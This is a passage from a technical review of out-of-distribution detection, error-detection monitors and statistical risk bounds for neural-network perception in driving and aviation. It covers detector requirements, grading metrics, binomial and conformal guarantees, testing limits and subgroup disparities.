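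Li and colleagues also describe a conflict between detecting a shift and coping with it. Engineers want a network to give the same answer in dim and bright light, but the better it does this, the harder it is to tell from its outputs that the light has changed. One popular remedy is to train the network to be uncertain on a sample of outliers. In the paper's CIFAR-10 experiment, this improved the detection of most new classes but cut accuracy by more than 10% on familiar classes in altered images. An engineer who wants a car to keep working in rain would therefore get a better detector but a less accurate classifier.

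### Four requirements derived from a safety goal

In *Towards Rigorous Design of OoD Detectors* (2023), a short position paper without experiments, Cheng, Wu and colleagues start with the safety goal and work back to the detector. They argue that detection techniques geared towards performance metrics, such as expected calibration error, are "not sufficient for establishing safety claims". Calibration error measures the gap between a network's confidence and its accuracy. A network that always reports 70% confidence and is wrong on 30% of inputs has no calibration error.

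They take the safety goal to be an error rate below some limit ε within a domain that people have specified, which corresponds to the ODD. Let H be the set of inputs in that domain, C the set on which the network is certain of its prediction, and A the set that the detector accepts. Their four requirements are then:

1. The detector accepts only inputs from the domain: A ⊆ H.
2. If the network is uncertain and the system reports "uncertain", that output counts as correct.
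3. If the network is certain, its error rate is below ε.
4. The detector accepts only inputs on which the network is certain: A ⊆ C.

The second and third requirements together yield the safety goal by a case split. Every input falls either inside C or outside it, so

P(error) = P(error | certain) · P(certain) + P(error | uncertain) · P(uncertain).

The third requirement keeps the first conditional probability below ε, and the second makes the other zero, so the total stays below ε. But the detector plays no part in this argument. The fourth requirement rules out cases where the network is uncertain but the detector finds nothing unusual, as might happen with a pedestrian half hidden by a parked van. Since neither the first nor the fourth requirement concerns the relationship between H and C, engineers can check them separately, the first with images from outside the domain and the fourth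 with images on which the network is uncertain.

A detector that rejects everything satisfies both containments, because the empty set is contained in every set, so the list also needs a minimum coverage. The containments also don't limit the error rate among accepted inputs. Suppose a network is certain about 1,000 inputs and wrong on five of them, an error rate of 0.5%. A detector that accepts only 100 of these inputs, including all five errors, satisfies the fourth requirement with an error rate of 5%. The second requirement treats every abstention as harmless, which is true only if the fallback is safe.

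Cheng and colleagues also suggest a more direct approach, in which it may be enough to provide evidence that, for a detector with a given threshold, the network's error rate inside the accepted region is below ε. They are sceptical of metrics, but this error rate is a selective risk, which can be read from a risk–coverage curve.

It also calls for a statistical hypothesis test, and suggests that the test population could be, for example, everything that a fleet with identical sensors records in a year. The fleet should also record scenes from outside the domain, so that engineers can check whether the detector accepts them. A manufacturer could gather such data by first selling the cameras as part of a driver-assistance feature. The paper suggests testing whether the network is certain about an input by altering the input slightly many times and checking the predictions, rather than trusting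 the network's own confidence. It also warns against defining a domain that a detector cannot recognise. If the domain is the city of Munich, a standard detector is unlikely to tell its streets from those of another German city, so the specification should refer to things like the weather or the features of pedestrians.

A point on a risk–coverage curve can formally meet the proposal without showing whether the detector accepted inputs from outside the ODD. In the earlier example of 1,000 road images, the average error on accepted predictions was 3.6%, which would satisfy a limit of 5%. But if the ODD is daytime driving in clear weather, the detector broke the first requirement by accepting 20 of the 100 images taken at night or in fog.

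The driving study by Henriksson and colleagues falls further short. It measured risk as 1 − IoU rather than as an error rate, and it set a separate threshold for each image, so there is no single accepted region to test. Its 15% limit did not come from a hazard analysis, and its test images came from other people's cameras. A manufacturer could fix all of these shortcomings with its own fleet data, so they are weaknesses of this evidence more than of the method.

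### What a perfect OOD detector would miss

Guérin and colleagues tested how well OOD detection can stand in for error detection. They used three datasets of small images as familiar data: CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 and SVHN, which contains house numbers. They paired each with nine OOD sets. Three contained new classes, three contained brightened, blurred or pixelated versions of the familiar images, and three contained adversarial images, which are deliberately altered to make a network fail. With two network designs, this gave 54 scenarios.

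The researchers simulated a perfect OOD detector by rejecting every image labelled OOD and accepting every other, then counted how many of the network's errors it rejected. The detector should do best on new classes, because the network can't classify them correctly, but the median share of errors it rejected across 18 such scenarios was below 93%. It did worse on altered and adversarial images, and it also rejected many that the network had classified correctly. The researchers conclude that very good OOD results can give a false impression of safety.

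The 93% figure is itself inflated, because it depends on the proportion of OOD images in the test. Their CIFAR-10 network misclassifies 6.3% of familiar test images. Given 10,000 familiar images and 10,000 of new classes, it would make 630 errors on the first group and 10,000 on the second, and a perfect OOD detector would reject 94% of these errors. If only one input in a hundred showed a new class, which might be closer to ordinary use, the network would make about 624 errors on familiar images and 100 on new classes in every 10,000 inputs. The same detector would reject only 14% of those errors.

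The researchers also compared six real monitors, including the softmax score and the Mahalanobis distance, with a statistical test for each pair across all 54 scenarios. The comparisons changed with the target. A method called Outside-the-Box, which draws boxes around the internal features of the training data and rejects whatever falls outside, caught the largest share of network errors, but it did not lead at catching OOD images. An engineer who chose from published OOD results could therefore pass over the monitor that catches the most errors. (Most of the monitors used the threshold that gave the best balance of precision and recall, an advantage that no engineer has before deployment.)

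Which data to fit a monitor on also depends on the target. Networks misclassify some of their training images, 127 out of 50,000 in one case. An OOD detector should treat those images as familiar, but an OMS detector should reject them. When they were left out of the fitting data, a simple version of Outside-the-Box caught 77% of errors instead of 75%, with almost no loss of precision. Henriksson and colleagues had already done this by fitting their distances only to correctly labelled pixels.

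Jaeger, Lüth and colleagues (2022), in *A Call to Reflect on Evaluation Practices for Failure Detection*, reached a similar result with a wider range of data, including microscope images of tissue and photographs from wildlife cameras. They averaged the selective risk over all thresholds. No method from the literature beat softmax-based scores across the full range of data. With a large pretrained network and CIFAR-100 images of subclasses missing from its training data, the average risk was 7.0% for the softmax score and 15.8% for the Mahalanobis distance. When a house-number classifier received CIFAR-10 photographs, the Mahalanobis distance did slightly better, at 4.9% against 5.3%. Methods designed for OOD detection were best mainly on inputs this unrelated to the training data, and a car's front camera rarely records such inputs.

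A designer doesn't have to choose between the two targets. Franc, Prusa and Paplham (2023), in *Reject option models comprising out-of-distribution detection*, derive the best possible rule when OOD inputs have no correct label. Suppose that a share π of inputs is OOD, that p_O(x) and p_I(x) are the probability densities of OOD and in-distribution inputs, and that r(x) is the expected loss from predicting on x if it is in-distribution. Rejecting an in-distribution input costs c₁, predicting on an OOD input costs c₂, and rejecting an OOD input costs c₃. Comparing the expected cost of accepting with that of rejecting gives the rule to accept x when

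r(x) + (c₂ − c₃) · [π / (1 − π)] · [p_O(x) / p_I(x)] ≤ c₁.

The first term detects likely errors on familiar inputs, and the second detects unfamiliar inputs. The second matters more when unfamiliar inputs are common or when acting on them is more harmful. A score based on one term alone is optimal only if the other term is negligible. Nobody knows p_O, the distribution of unfamiliar inputs, so a designer has to approximate it with an OOD score and choose how to weight the two terms.

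### Three monitors on a runway detector

Dario and colleagues put the three kinds of monitor in series. They trained a small object detector, YOLOv5-n, on synthetic images made with Google Earth Studio. They removed about a third of the original training images because these were outside the ODD. The test set had 2,212 images of 79 other runways, again including approaches from outside the ODD. They counted an image as an error if the network missed the runway or drew a false or badly placed box.

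The ODD monitor compared the aircraft's position and attitude with the permitted ranges. The OOD monitor measured each image's brightness, saturation, entropy (how varied its pixel values are) and amount of edges, and rejected images with values at the extremes of the training range. The OMS monitor was a version of Outside-the-Box that used features from just before the network's output.

They graded the monitors with three measures from *Unifying Evaluation of Machine Learning Safety Monitors* (Guerin, Ferreira and colleagues, 2022), an earlier paper by some of the same researchers. In the simple form used here, safety gain is the share of all images that the network gets wrong and the monitor rejects. Residual hazard is the share that the network gets wrong and the monitor accepts. Availability cost is the share that the network gets right and the monitor rejects. The last column in this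 table follows from the other three and does not appear in the paper.

| Monitors | Safety gain | Residual hazard | Availability cost | Error rate on accepted images |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0% | 20.2% | 0% | 20.2% |
| ODD | 4.6% | 15.6% | 15.9% | 19.6% |
| OOD | 4.1% | 16.1% | 15.0% | 19.9% |
| OMS | 4.0% | 16.2% | 6.6% | 18.1% |
| ODD and OOD | 7.4% | 12.7% | 27.5% | 19.5% |
| ODD and OMS | 7.4% | 12.7% | 20.3% | 17.6% |
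| OOD and OMS | 7.1% | 13.1% | 20.2% | 18.0% |
| All three | 9.7% | 10.5% | 31.1% | 17.7% |

Each monitor alone caught about a fifth of the errors, and all three together caught nearly half. The authors write that the combined gains nearly match the sum of the individual ones, which they take as a sign that the monitors complement each other. The individual gains of all three monitors add up to 12.7%, so about a quarter of that total overlapped.

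The last column is less encouraging. The three monitors together rejected 41% of the images and achieved a safety gain of 9.7%, but rejecting 41% at random would have achieved nearly as much, 8.2%. The error rate on accepted images fell only from 20.2% to 17.7%. Adding the OOD monitor to the other two lowered the residual hazard from 12.7% to 10.5% but did not lower the error rate on accepted images. The OMS monitor was the most selective, since about 38% of the images it rejected were errors, against 22% for the ODD monitor and 21% for the OOD monitor.

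The ODD monitor can still be useful even though the network's error rate was about the same outside the permitted ranges (22% of images) as inside them (20%). A safety claim covers only the ODD, and the system has to reject images from outside it even when the network is right about them. Counting those rejections as lost availability judges the monitor by how well it detects the network's errors, but its purpose is to detect images outside the ODD.

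A second experiment added brightness, fog, noise and two kinds of blur to the test images, at three strengths each. The network was wrong on 82% of the images with strong noise. The OOD monitor rejected all of these images, while the OMS monitor missed 94% of the errors. The OMS monitor uses the network's features, which the noise presumably disturbed too. With medium fog, the OOD monitor detected the change in most images but did not identify which ones the network would get wrong. It rejected 79% of the foggy images, yet the network was wrong on 29% of those it accepted, compared with 26% of all foggy images.

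Dario and colleagues acknowledge that the monitored system's availability is still too low for safety-critical use. They chose simple monitors to illustrate the categories, so better ones might reject fewer good images.

### Comparing the grades

For the earlier example of 1,000 road images, the usual grades come out as follows.

| Grade | Value in the example | Applies to one threshold | Takes account of the network's errors | Can include harm from a rejection |
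|---|---|---|---|---|
| AUROC for OOD inputs | between 0.72 and 0.98 | no | no | no |
| Detection rate at a fixed false rejection rate | 80% at 10% | yes | no | no |
| Selective risk | 3.6% at 83% coverage | yes | yes | no |
| Safety gain, residual hazard, availability cost | 7.5%, 3.0%, 9.5% | yes | yes | yes |

The AUROC can mislead even when every OOD input is also an error. Suppose that a test set has ten familiar images (F) and four unfamiliar ones in which the network has labelled a pedestrian as road (P). Two detectors rank them from the highest score to the lowest:

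- Detector A: F F P P P P F F F F F F F F
- Detector B: P P P F F F F F F F F F F P

Under detector A, every P image outranks eight of the ten F images, so the AUROC is 32/40, or 0.80. Under detector B, three P images outrank all ten F images and the fourth outranks none, so the AUROC is 30/40, or 0.75. Suppose the system may reject at most one familiar image in ten. Detector A's two highest-ranked images are both familiar, so it can reject only the first, and the system acts on all four images with missed pedestrians. Detector B rejects three of those four. The AUROC is higher for A because it also counts thresholds that reject too many familiar images for anyone to use.

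Franc and colleagues found the same kind of reversal in a test on synthetic data. They required each method to accept at least 70% of in-distribution inputs and at most 20% of OOD ones. A method with an AUROC of 0.88 had a selective risk (the error rate on accepted in-distribution inputs) of 15.7%, while one with an AUROC of 0.86 had 14.3%. A score that combined error detection with OOD detection, as their formula recommends, had a selective risk of 13.3% and an AUROC of 0.88. Humblot-Renaux, Escalera and Moeslund (2023), in *Beyond AUROC & co. for evaluating out-of-distribution detection performance*, also object that evaluation with the usual metrics gives little weight to the threshold, and propose a metric that penalises poor separation between the scores of familiar and unfamiliar inputs.

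A detection rate at a fixed false rejection rate avoids the averaging over thresholds, and would have ranked detector B first. It still takes no account of the network's errors. Selective risk does, but it ignores what rejecting an input does to the system. Guerin and colleagues designed their measures to include that. In their general form, each input has a safety return S, which adds up how safe the system's situation is from that moment on, and a mission return M, which does the same for progress on its task. Averaged over the inputs in the ODD,

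safety gain = S(with monitor) − S(without monitor),

residual hazard = S(with perfect perception) − S(with monitor),

availability cost = M(without monitor) − M(with monitor).

Safety gain and residual hazard add up to the hazard of the unmonitored network. If S is 0 for an accepted error and 1 otherwise, and M is 0 for a rejected correct answer and 1 otherwise, the measures reduce to the counts used for the runway. An engineer can replace these values with an estimate of harm, and has to state that estimate openly.

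Grading the monitor by collisions instead of detection errors changed the result in a simulated emergency-braking test. In 53 simulations with faults such as smoke, sun flare and missing blocks of pixels, a car drove through a city and a pedestrian stepped out between parked cars. The monitor stopped the car when the image lost contrast or when detected objects appeared implausibly from one frame to the next. When scored by detection errors in single images, it had a safety gain of 0.187, a residual hazard of 0.060 and an availability cost of 0.065, so it seemed to remove three quarters of the hazard with little loss of availability. When scored by collisions, its safety gain and residual hazard were both 0.075, and its availability cost was 0.800. About eight of the 53 runs would have ended in a collision without the monitor, and it prevented about half of those.

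Part of the loss of availability comes from the simulation, which ended a run at the first emergency stop and counted all its remaining frames as lost. A real car could drive on after a false alarm. But the simulated car could stop within a single frame, which makes the monitor look more effective than it would be in a real car.

The gap was also wide for a drone that has to pick an emergency landing site from a camera image. When the researchers graded each candidate site separately, the monitor had a safety gain of 0.805 and a residual hazard of 0.195. When they graded the site where the drone would actually land, the gain was 0.108 and the residual hazard 0.212. If the monitor rejects a good site, the drone may have no better option than opening its parachute where it is, so on some images the monitor made matters worse, which neither coverage nor selective risk would show.

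The three measures still depend on the test data. Guerin and colleagues assume in their experiments that the test images represent the ODD, and say that this would need strong justification in practice. They also stress that a grade holds only for one network in one domain. *Explaining Unreliable Perception in Automated Driving* (2025), by other researchers, uses the same three measures to grade a monitor for a car's perception.

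### Errors of unequal severity

Guerin and colleagues point out that, for a road sign classifier, misreading a 30 limit as a 20 limit matters less than misreading a stop sign as a 30 limit. Counting all errors equally is therefore misleading, and even more so when images are labelled pixel by pixel, because the most dangerous errors may cover very few pixels.

In a hypothetical image of 10,000 pixels, a pedestrian fills 100. The network confidently labels all 100 as road and also mislabels 400 pixels along the edges of trees and buildings, for an error rate of 5%. A detector then rejects 1,000 pixels, including 380 of the 400 edge errors but none of the pedestrian. Of the 9,000 accepted pixels, 120 are wrong, so the error rate falls to 1.3%. The detector has removed about three quarters of the errors, but the car would still drive at the pedestrian because those pixels are still accepted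 as road.

Weighting the errors by severity reveals the problem. If a pedestrian pixel labelled as road counts 100 times as much as an edge error, the total falls from 10,400 to 10,020, or less than 4%. *IDD-AW* (2023), which presents driving images in bad weather and unstructured traffic, proposes a similar measure called "Safe mIoU", which modifies the usual average overlap to account for dangerous confusions involving classes such as pedestrians and vehicles. In some of its example images, Safe mIoU is more than 20% lower than the ordinary score.

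Weighting pixels individually still doesn't distinguish 100 wrong pixels that form a thin outline around ten pedestrians from 100 that cover one pedestrian completely. *Safety Metrics for Semantic Segmentation in Autonomous Driving* (Cheng, Knoll and Liao, 2021) therefore proposes metrics that depend on how the wrong pixels cluster and where in the image they lie. The weight of 100 in the example is arbitrary, and the same detector would look excellent with a weight of 1, so a manufacturer would have to derive its own weight from the vehicle's hazard analysis.

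## Setting the threshold and bounding the error that remains

Weighting errors by severity helps a manufacturer decide which errors to count, but every count comes from a finite set of test images at one threshold. To use the result in a safety claim, engineers must fix the threshold before the system goes into use and state how far the true error rate might exceed the measured one. If the test inputs are independent draws from the conditions of use, engineers can calculate an upper limit on the true error rate with a stated confidence. This limit is the strongest argument for using rejection scores as safety evidence because it holds for any network and any score. A poor score reduces coverage but does not invalidate the limit.

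### Chow's rule and the risk–coverage trade-off

The idea of a classifier that may abstain goes back to papers that C. K. Chow published in 1957 and 1970. Chow assumed that the designer knows the true probability P(k|x) of each class k for an input x. Suppose that a wrong answer costs 1 and a rejection costs c. Accepting the most probable class then has an expected cost of 1 − maxₖ P(k|x), so the cheapest rule is to accept x when

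maxₖ P(k|x) ≥ 1 − c.

If a rejection is a tenth as bad as an error, the system should answer only when the most probable class has a probability of at least 90%. The loss formula of Franc and colleagues reduces to this rule when no input is OOD and all errors are equally bad.

Chow's rule requires true probabilities, which softmax values often don't match, and a cost for each rejection. Geifman and El-Yaniv doubt that anyone could name a meaningful cost for disengaging a car's autopilot. They instead limit the selective risk and maximize coverage within that limit. *Optimal strategies for reject option classifiers* (2021) calls this the bounded-improvement model, in contrast to Chow's cost-based model.

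El-Yaniv and Wiener (2010), in *On the Foundations of Noise-free Selective Classification*, asked which combinations of risk and coverage a learning algorithm can achieve. They call a pair (r, c) achievable if, with probability at least 1 − δ, an algorithm trained on m labelled examples produces a classifier with risk at most r and coverage at least c. They paid special attention to zero risk, for which their strategy keeps every candidate function that fits all the training examples and accepts an input only if all these functions agree on it. If the true labelling rule is among the candidates, no accepted answer can be wrong.

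The share of inputs the strategy must reject depends on the number of candidate classifiers. With a finite number, the guaranteed upper limit on that share shrinks in proportion to 1/m, where m is the number of training examples. With infinitely many, the strategy can end up rejecting every input. El-Yaniv and Wiener construct a distribution of inputs on which this happens to any learner that ensures zero risk, even with linear classifiers. Their analysis also assumes noise-free data, in which one of the candidates labels every input correctly. Neither a finite set of candidates nor noise-free data is a useful assumption for deep networks and camera images, so later researchers aimed for a small risk with high confidence instead of zero risk with certainty.

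### An algorithm that returns a bound

Geifman and El-Yaniv's algorithm takes a trained network, a confidence score, a target risk r\*, a small allowed probability δ that the guarantee fails, and m labelled inputs not used in training. It runs as follows.

1. Sort the labelled inputs by confidence.
2. Take the confidence of the middle input in the remaining range (at first, the whole list) as the threshold. Count the accepted inputs, n, and the errors among them, x.
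3. Compute an upper bound b on the selective risk at this threshold.
4. If b is below r\*, loosen the threshold to accept more inputs; otherwise tighten it. Halve the remaining range and return to the second step, for k = ⌈log₂ m⌉ rounds in total.
5. Output the last threshold together with its bound.

The bound in the third step is the solution b of

Σⱼ₌₀ˣ C(n, j) bʲ (1 − b)ⁿ⁻ʲ = δ/k,

where C(n, j) is the number of ways to choose j inputs out of n. The left side is the probability of seeing x errors or fewer if the true error rate is b. Any rate above b would make a result this good very unlikely. Dividing δ by k allows for the k attempts, since each attempt is another opportunity to be misled by luck.

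The probability δ refers to the random draw of the labelled inputs. If many engineers each collected their own sample and ran the procedure, at most a fraction δ of them should get a selective risk above the bound. The guarantee doesn't give the probability that a particular accepted answer is correct.

On ImageNet, Geifman and El-Yaniv used about 25,000 labelled photographs to set the threshold and about 25,000 others to test it. They asked for an error of at most 2% with 99.9% confidence, and counted an answer as correct if the right class was among the network's five best guesses. A ResNet-50 network accepted 59% of the test images with an error of 1.89%. When only the best guess counted, the share accepted under the same target fell to 26%. The networks are long out of date, but the experiment showed in 2017 that the method could work on large collections of photographs.

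However, the published bound of 2.00% for the 59% result is lower than the equation gives. The sample had about 14,800 accepted images and about 269 errors, and solving the equation with k = 15 gives roughly 2.3%. Dividing by k is also too lenient, because the proof assumes the thresholds are fixed in advance, while the search chooses each one from the results so far. Allowing for all 25,000 thresholds the search could have reached raises the bound to about 2.5%. These corrections are small here, and a slightly stricter threshold would offset them.

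Researchers have recently avoided the second problem by fixing the candidate thresholds before looking at any calibration labels. Gogulapati did this in *ShiftGuard* (2026), a small study of one CIFAR-10 network. Five scores, each with 21 thresholds and three sample sizes, made 315 rules, and the study split the permitted 5% chance of failure equally among them. Certifying an error rate below 5% then requires at least 171 accepted calibration images, even if the network classifies all of them correctly. With 250 calibration images, no threshold on a score based on distance between internal features could be certified at a 5% error rate. With 1,000, a rule using a score based on how evenly the softmax values were spread accepted 84.8% of the test images, and the network misclassified 2.05% of those.

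The gap between 2.05% and 5% is typical of such bounds, and Gogulapati insists on distinguishing the target, the bound and the error observed on test images. If its assumptions hold, the bound provides a certification that a low observed error alone does not.

A simpler method is to choose the threshold on one labelled sample and compute a single bound on a fresh one. This uses some of the labelled data to choose the threshold, but the bound then needs no correction for trying many thresholds. *Risk-Controlled Lean-as-Judge for Natural-Language Mathematical Reasoning* (2026), which applies these bounds to automated checks of mathematical answers, includes a version of this method.

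Coverage, the share of inputs that the system accepts, also needs a bound. *A Joint Finite-Sample Certificate for Adaptive Selective Conformal Risk Control* (2026) points out that the classic methods bound the selective risk for one target without bounding coverage. A car could therefore meet its error limit and still reject far more inputs than its designers planned.

### What a given number of test inputs can support

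With one threshold fixed in advance and no observed errors, the binomial equation simplifies to (1 − b)ⁿ = δ. At 95% confidence, δ is 0.05 and the bound b is close to 3/n. The table applies the full equation to several cases, assuming independent inputs. The first row uses the earlier example of 1,000 road images, and the last column gives the 95% upper bound on the error among accepted inputs.

| Accepted test inputs | Errors | Thresholds tried on the same data | Upper bound |
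|---|---|---|---|
| 830 | 30 | 1 | 4.9% |
| 3,000 | 0 | 1 | 0.10% |
| 3,000 | 10 | 1 | 0.56% |
| 3,000 | 0 | 60 | 0.24% |
| 3,000,000 | 0 | 1 | 0.0001% |

The fourth row divides the 5% by 60, the number of threshold steps in the driving study. This correction more than doubles the bound. The driving study could not use that row because it set different thresholds for each image. The last row shows a claim of one error in a million accepted inputs.

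The choice of formula also affects how many calibration inputs are needed. Zhou and Wang (2026), in *False Sense of Safety in Selective Signal Classification*, compared the exact binomial bound with the Hoeffding bound, a looser formula that many engineers know. They allowed a 10% chance of failure, spread over 200 candidate thresholds. To certify an error below 5%, the exact bound requires 149 accepted inputs without a mistake. The Hoeffding bound requires 1,520, so it could not have certified even a perfect detector with 200 calibration inputs.

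They also simulated skipping the bound and picking the most permissive threshold whose measured error is within the budget. With 200 calibration inputs and a budget of 5%, the error on fresh data exceeded 5% in 49% of trials when a tenth of all inputs were errors, and in 73% when three tenths were. This happens because the search favours thresholds that happened to look good on the calibration sample. Rules with an exact bound never exceeded the budget in these trials, but at 5% they accepted less than 1% of inputs, while the uncorrected rule accepted 85% in the easier setting. That difference gives engineers an incentive to leave out the correction, but the remedy is a larger calibration sample or a better score.

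### Failure rates too low to test

At ten images a second, one error per million accepted images means an error about every 28 hours. Few of these errors would cause a collision, but for some functions the tolerable rate is many orders of magnitude lower. Butler and Finelli (1993), in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, worked through the case of aircraft control software with a permitted failure probability of one in a billion for a ten-hour flight. If the software handles ten inputs a second, the permitted failure probability per input is 2.78 × 10⁻¹⁵.

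Software that just meets this limit would run for an average of ten billion hours, or 1.14 million years, before its first failure. Testing 10,000 copies in parallel would shorten the average wait to 114 years. Demonstrating the rate with 95% confidence would take about three times as long, even if no copy failed during the test.

Repairing each fault and extrapolating the improvement doesn't help much either. Butler and Finelli fitted a trend to the failure rates of six programs as programmers removed bugs. For one program, the trend predicted an acceptable failure rate after 23 repairs, but finding the 23rd bug alone would take about 340,000 years. A manufacturer that retrains a network after every failure and projects the trend forward would rely on the same kind of extrapolation.

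Multiplying the network's error rate by the detector's does not by itself reduce the testing needed. Suppose that a network is wrong on one input in a thousand and its detector accepts one in a thousand of those wrong outputs. Together they would let through one error per million inputs. The detector's rate has to be measured on inputs where the network is wrong. Showing with 95% confidence that it is below one in a thousand takes about 3,000 network errors, all of them rejected, and collecting that many errors takes about three million inputs. Testing the combined rate directly would take about as many. Fewer would be enough if the detector's failures were assumed to be unrelated to the network's, but Butler and Finelli criticise the equivalent assumption about backup programs and argue that no experiment can establish independence at such low failure rates.

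*Software Reliability and the Misuse of Statistics* notes that IEC 61508, the general standard for functional safety, recommends statistical testing but recognises that extremely high reliability is very hard to demonstrate this way. It also cites a 1993 paper by Littlewood and Strigini on the limits of what anyone can establish about software that needs such reliability.

The limit applies only to very small rates. Showing fewer than one dangerous failure in 10,000 hours takes about 30,000 failure-free hours, which a hundred cars could drive in 300 hours each. Selective risk can therefore support a modest requirement on one component. For a much stricter claim about the whole vehicle, the manufacturer needs other kinds of evidence, such as independent sensors or a restricted speed.

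### Choosing a threshold before the threat is known

A binomial bound requires labelled inputs from the conditions of use, but manufacturers add detectors because they expect conditions they could not sample. Dang, Delmas and colleagues (2024), in *Can we Defend Against the Unknown?*, measured how much worse a threshold performs when the engineer setting it has no examples of the threat the detector will encounter.

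The set-up resembled that of Guérin and colleagues, with the same three collections of small images, two network designs for each, and nine threats made up of new classes, altered images and adversarial attacks. Four scores, including the softmax score and the Mahalanobis distance, gave 24 monitors, which had to reject the network's errors, whatever their cause. For each threat the researchers set the threshold on four different tuning sets:

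- familiar images only;
- familiar images and examples of the threat;
- familiar images and examples of the other eight threats;
- familiar images and examples of all nine.

The study tested every threshold on separate familiar images and separate examples of the threat. It used two criteria for picking a threshold, which brought the total to 1,728 results. One was the g-mean, √(recall × specificity), where recall is the share of wrong predictions that the monitor rejects and specificity is the share of correct predictions that it accepts. The other was the F1 score, which balances recall against precision, the share of rejected predictions that were wrong. When the study first used F1 without balancing the numbers of correct and wrong predictions, the chosen threshold rejected every test image in 116 of 864 cases.

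Thresholds tuned with examples of the actual threat did best, and a mixture of eight other threats did not make up for lacking those examples. Without knowledge of the threat, the best approach was to use familiar images alone and maximise the g-mean. This beat the mixture on g-mean and roughly matched it on F1. Adding the actual threat to the other eight made no detectable difference, apparently because its examples were too few to move the threshold.

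Dang and colleagues examined one case in detail, a Mahalanobis monitor for CIFAR-10 under an adversarial attack. The network still classified some altered images correctly but misclassified others that the attack had barely changed, so the scores of correct and wrong predictions spread out and overlapped. As a criterion for setting the threshold, F1 led the monitor to reject too many predictions, while the g-mean led it to accept too many.

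They conclude that nobody should expect comparable performance without prior knowledge of the threat, and that earlier evaluations may have been too optimistic because they assumed it. Their statistical tests compare the rankings of the four approaches over 216 cases. This makes the ordering fairly reliable for small images, but it does not show how many more errors get through when the threshold is set with poor knowledge of the threat. The practical lesson for safety engineers is to identify specific threats through hazard analysis, as the paper recommends, and collect examples of them. If the sample contained no fog, a threshold's error bound can be valid for familiar images but does not extend to foggy ones.

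### Dependent frames and hidden groups

Consecutive video frames are not independent trials. At ten frames a second, a camera records 3,000 frames in five minutes, but they might show only 30 encounters with other road users. If the network recognises a cyclist in one frame, it will probably recognise the same cyclist a tenth of a second later. In the extreme case where every frame of an encounter gives the same result, the test contains only 30 independent trials. If the network makes no errors, the upper bound on its error rate is then 9.5%, compared with 0.1% for 3,000 independent trials.

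Pixels are an even worse unit. A Cityscapes image has about two million pixels, so the 500 validation images in the driving study contain about a billion. Using that number in the binomial equation would give a tiny margin of error, even though the sample has only 500 images from a handful of cities. Engineers can restore independence by taking one frame from each of many separate drives. They can also treat each encounter with a road user as one trial, and count it as a failure if the network misses the road user for a dangerous length of time. Counting encounters requires far more driving for the same number of trials, but the failures it counts are closer to those that could injure someone.

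Averages can also hide a network's poor performance on one group. Jones, Sagawa and colleagues (2020) found in *Selective Classification Can Magnify Disparities Across Groups* that rejecting inputs can widen the accuracy gap between groups. They used five datasets in which networks tend to learn a misleading association. One dataset tested whether networks could recognise fluid around the lung in chest X-rays. Patients with this condition often have a chest tube, so a network can learn to look for the tube. It then misses the fluid in patients without a tube, who are the most likely to need treatment.

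In all five datasets, rejecting the least confident predictions raised the average accuracy. The effect on the worst-served group varied:

- For photographs of celebrities labelled by hair colour, the group's accuracy fell as rejection became stricter.
- For the chest X-rays, a collection of bird photographs and a set of online comments, it rose at some thresholds and fell at others.
- For pairs of sentences that the network had to compare, it rose from 65% to 75% when the system rejected half of all inputs, while the next-worst group rose from 77% to 95%.

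Jones and colleagues explain this with the margin, which equals the network's confidence when its prediction is right and the negative of its confidence when the prediction is wrong. A confidence threshold τ rejects every input whose margin lies between −τ and τ. The errors that remain have margins below −τ, so in a group with many confident errors, rejection barely lowers the error rate on accepted inputs or even raises it.

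Suppose the margins in a large group follow a bell curve with mean 1 and standard deviation 1, while those in a small group have mean −0.25 and the same spread. With nothing rejected, the network is right on 84% of the large group and 40% of the small one. A threshold of τ = 1 raises accuracy to 96% on the large group but lowers it to 32% on the small one. If the small group makes up 5% of all inputs, overall accuracy still rises from 82% to 94%, so the small group's decline can't be seen in the overall figures. Jones and colleagues prove that for symmetric margin distributions of a certain shape, which includes bell curves, stricter rejection steadily raises accuracy for groups that start above 50% and steadily lowers it for groups that start below.

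On the worst group, the classifiers did substantially worse than hypothetical ones that accepted the same numbers of correct and incorrect predictions but spread them over the groups at random. The overall numbers of right and wrong answers rejected therefore don't fully explain the uneven benefit. Training the network to reach similar accuracy in all groups fixed much of the problem, and rejection then helped every group. This training requires someone to identify the groups and label the training data by group.

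A manufacturer could also compute a separate bound for each group, but this takes a lot of data. In the earlier road example, the detector accepted 20 images taken at night or in fog and the network was wrong on 10 of them, so the 95% upper bound on the error rate for such accepted images is about 70%. To show an error rate below 0.1% in each of 20 groups, with 95% confidence in all 20 results together, a manufacturer would need about 6,000 accepted inputs per group, or 120,000 in total, with no mistakes on any of them.

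Zhou and Wang simulated six groups, set the threshold on three and tested it on the other three. With a permitted failure rate of 10% and an error budget of 10%, the exact bound failed in 27% of trials, although it had never failed when all six groups were in both samples. Setting a threshold for each calibration group and using the strictest one cut failures to 1% of trials, but coverage fell from 62% to 2%. Even with the strictest threshold, no theorem guarantees that the bound holds for a group missing from the calibration data.

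### Conformal guarantees and long-run averages

Conformal prediction outputs a set of labels that should contain the true one, instead of a single label or a rejection. An engineer chooses a measure of how badly a label fits an input, such as one minus the label's softmax value, and computes it for the true labels of n calibration inputs. For a permitted miss rate α, the cut-off is the ⌈(n + 1)(1 − α)⌉-th smallest of these values. With 999 calibration inputs and α = 5%, it is the 950th smallest. The set for a new input contains every label whose value is at or below the cut-off.

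The guarantee holds if the new input is exchangeable with the calibration inputs, meaning that every ordering of the 1,000 inputs was equally likely. The value of the new input's true label is then equally likely to hold any rank among the 1,000 (ties aside), so it has a 95% probability of falling within the first 950. This requires no assumptions about the network, but a poor network yields larger sets, and a set containing both "road" and "pedestrian" may give the car little to act on.

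That 95% is an average over inputs. If 90% of images are taken in daytime and their prediction sets contain the true label 99% of the time, the sets for the remaining 10%, taken at night, could contain it only 59% of the time and the average would still be 95%.

Turning the sets into a rejection rule weakens the guarantee further. Suppose the system acts only when the set has exactly one label, which happens for half of all inputs. A 5% miss rate over all inputs then allows an error rate of up to 10% on the inputs it acts on, because all the misses may be among them. The same ranking can be applied to an OOD score, so that the detector rejects the most unusual 5%. This limits the false rejection rate to 5% but does not limit the share of OOD inputs that the detector accepts.

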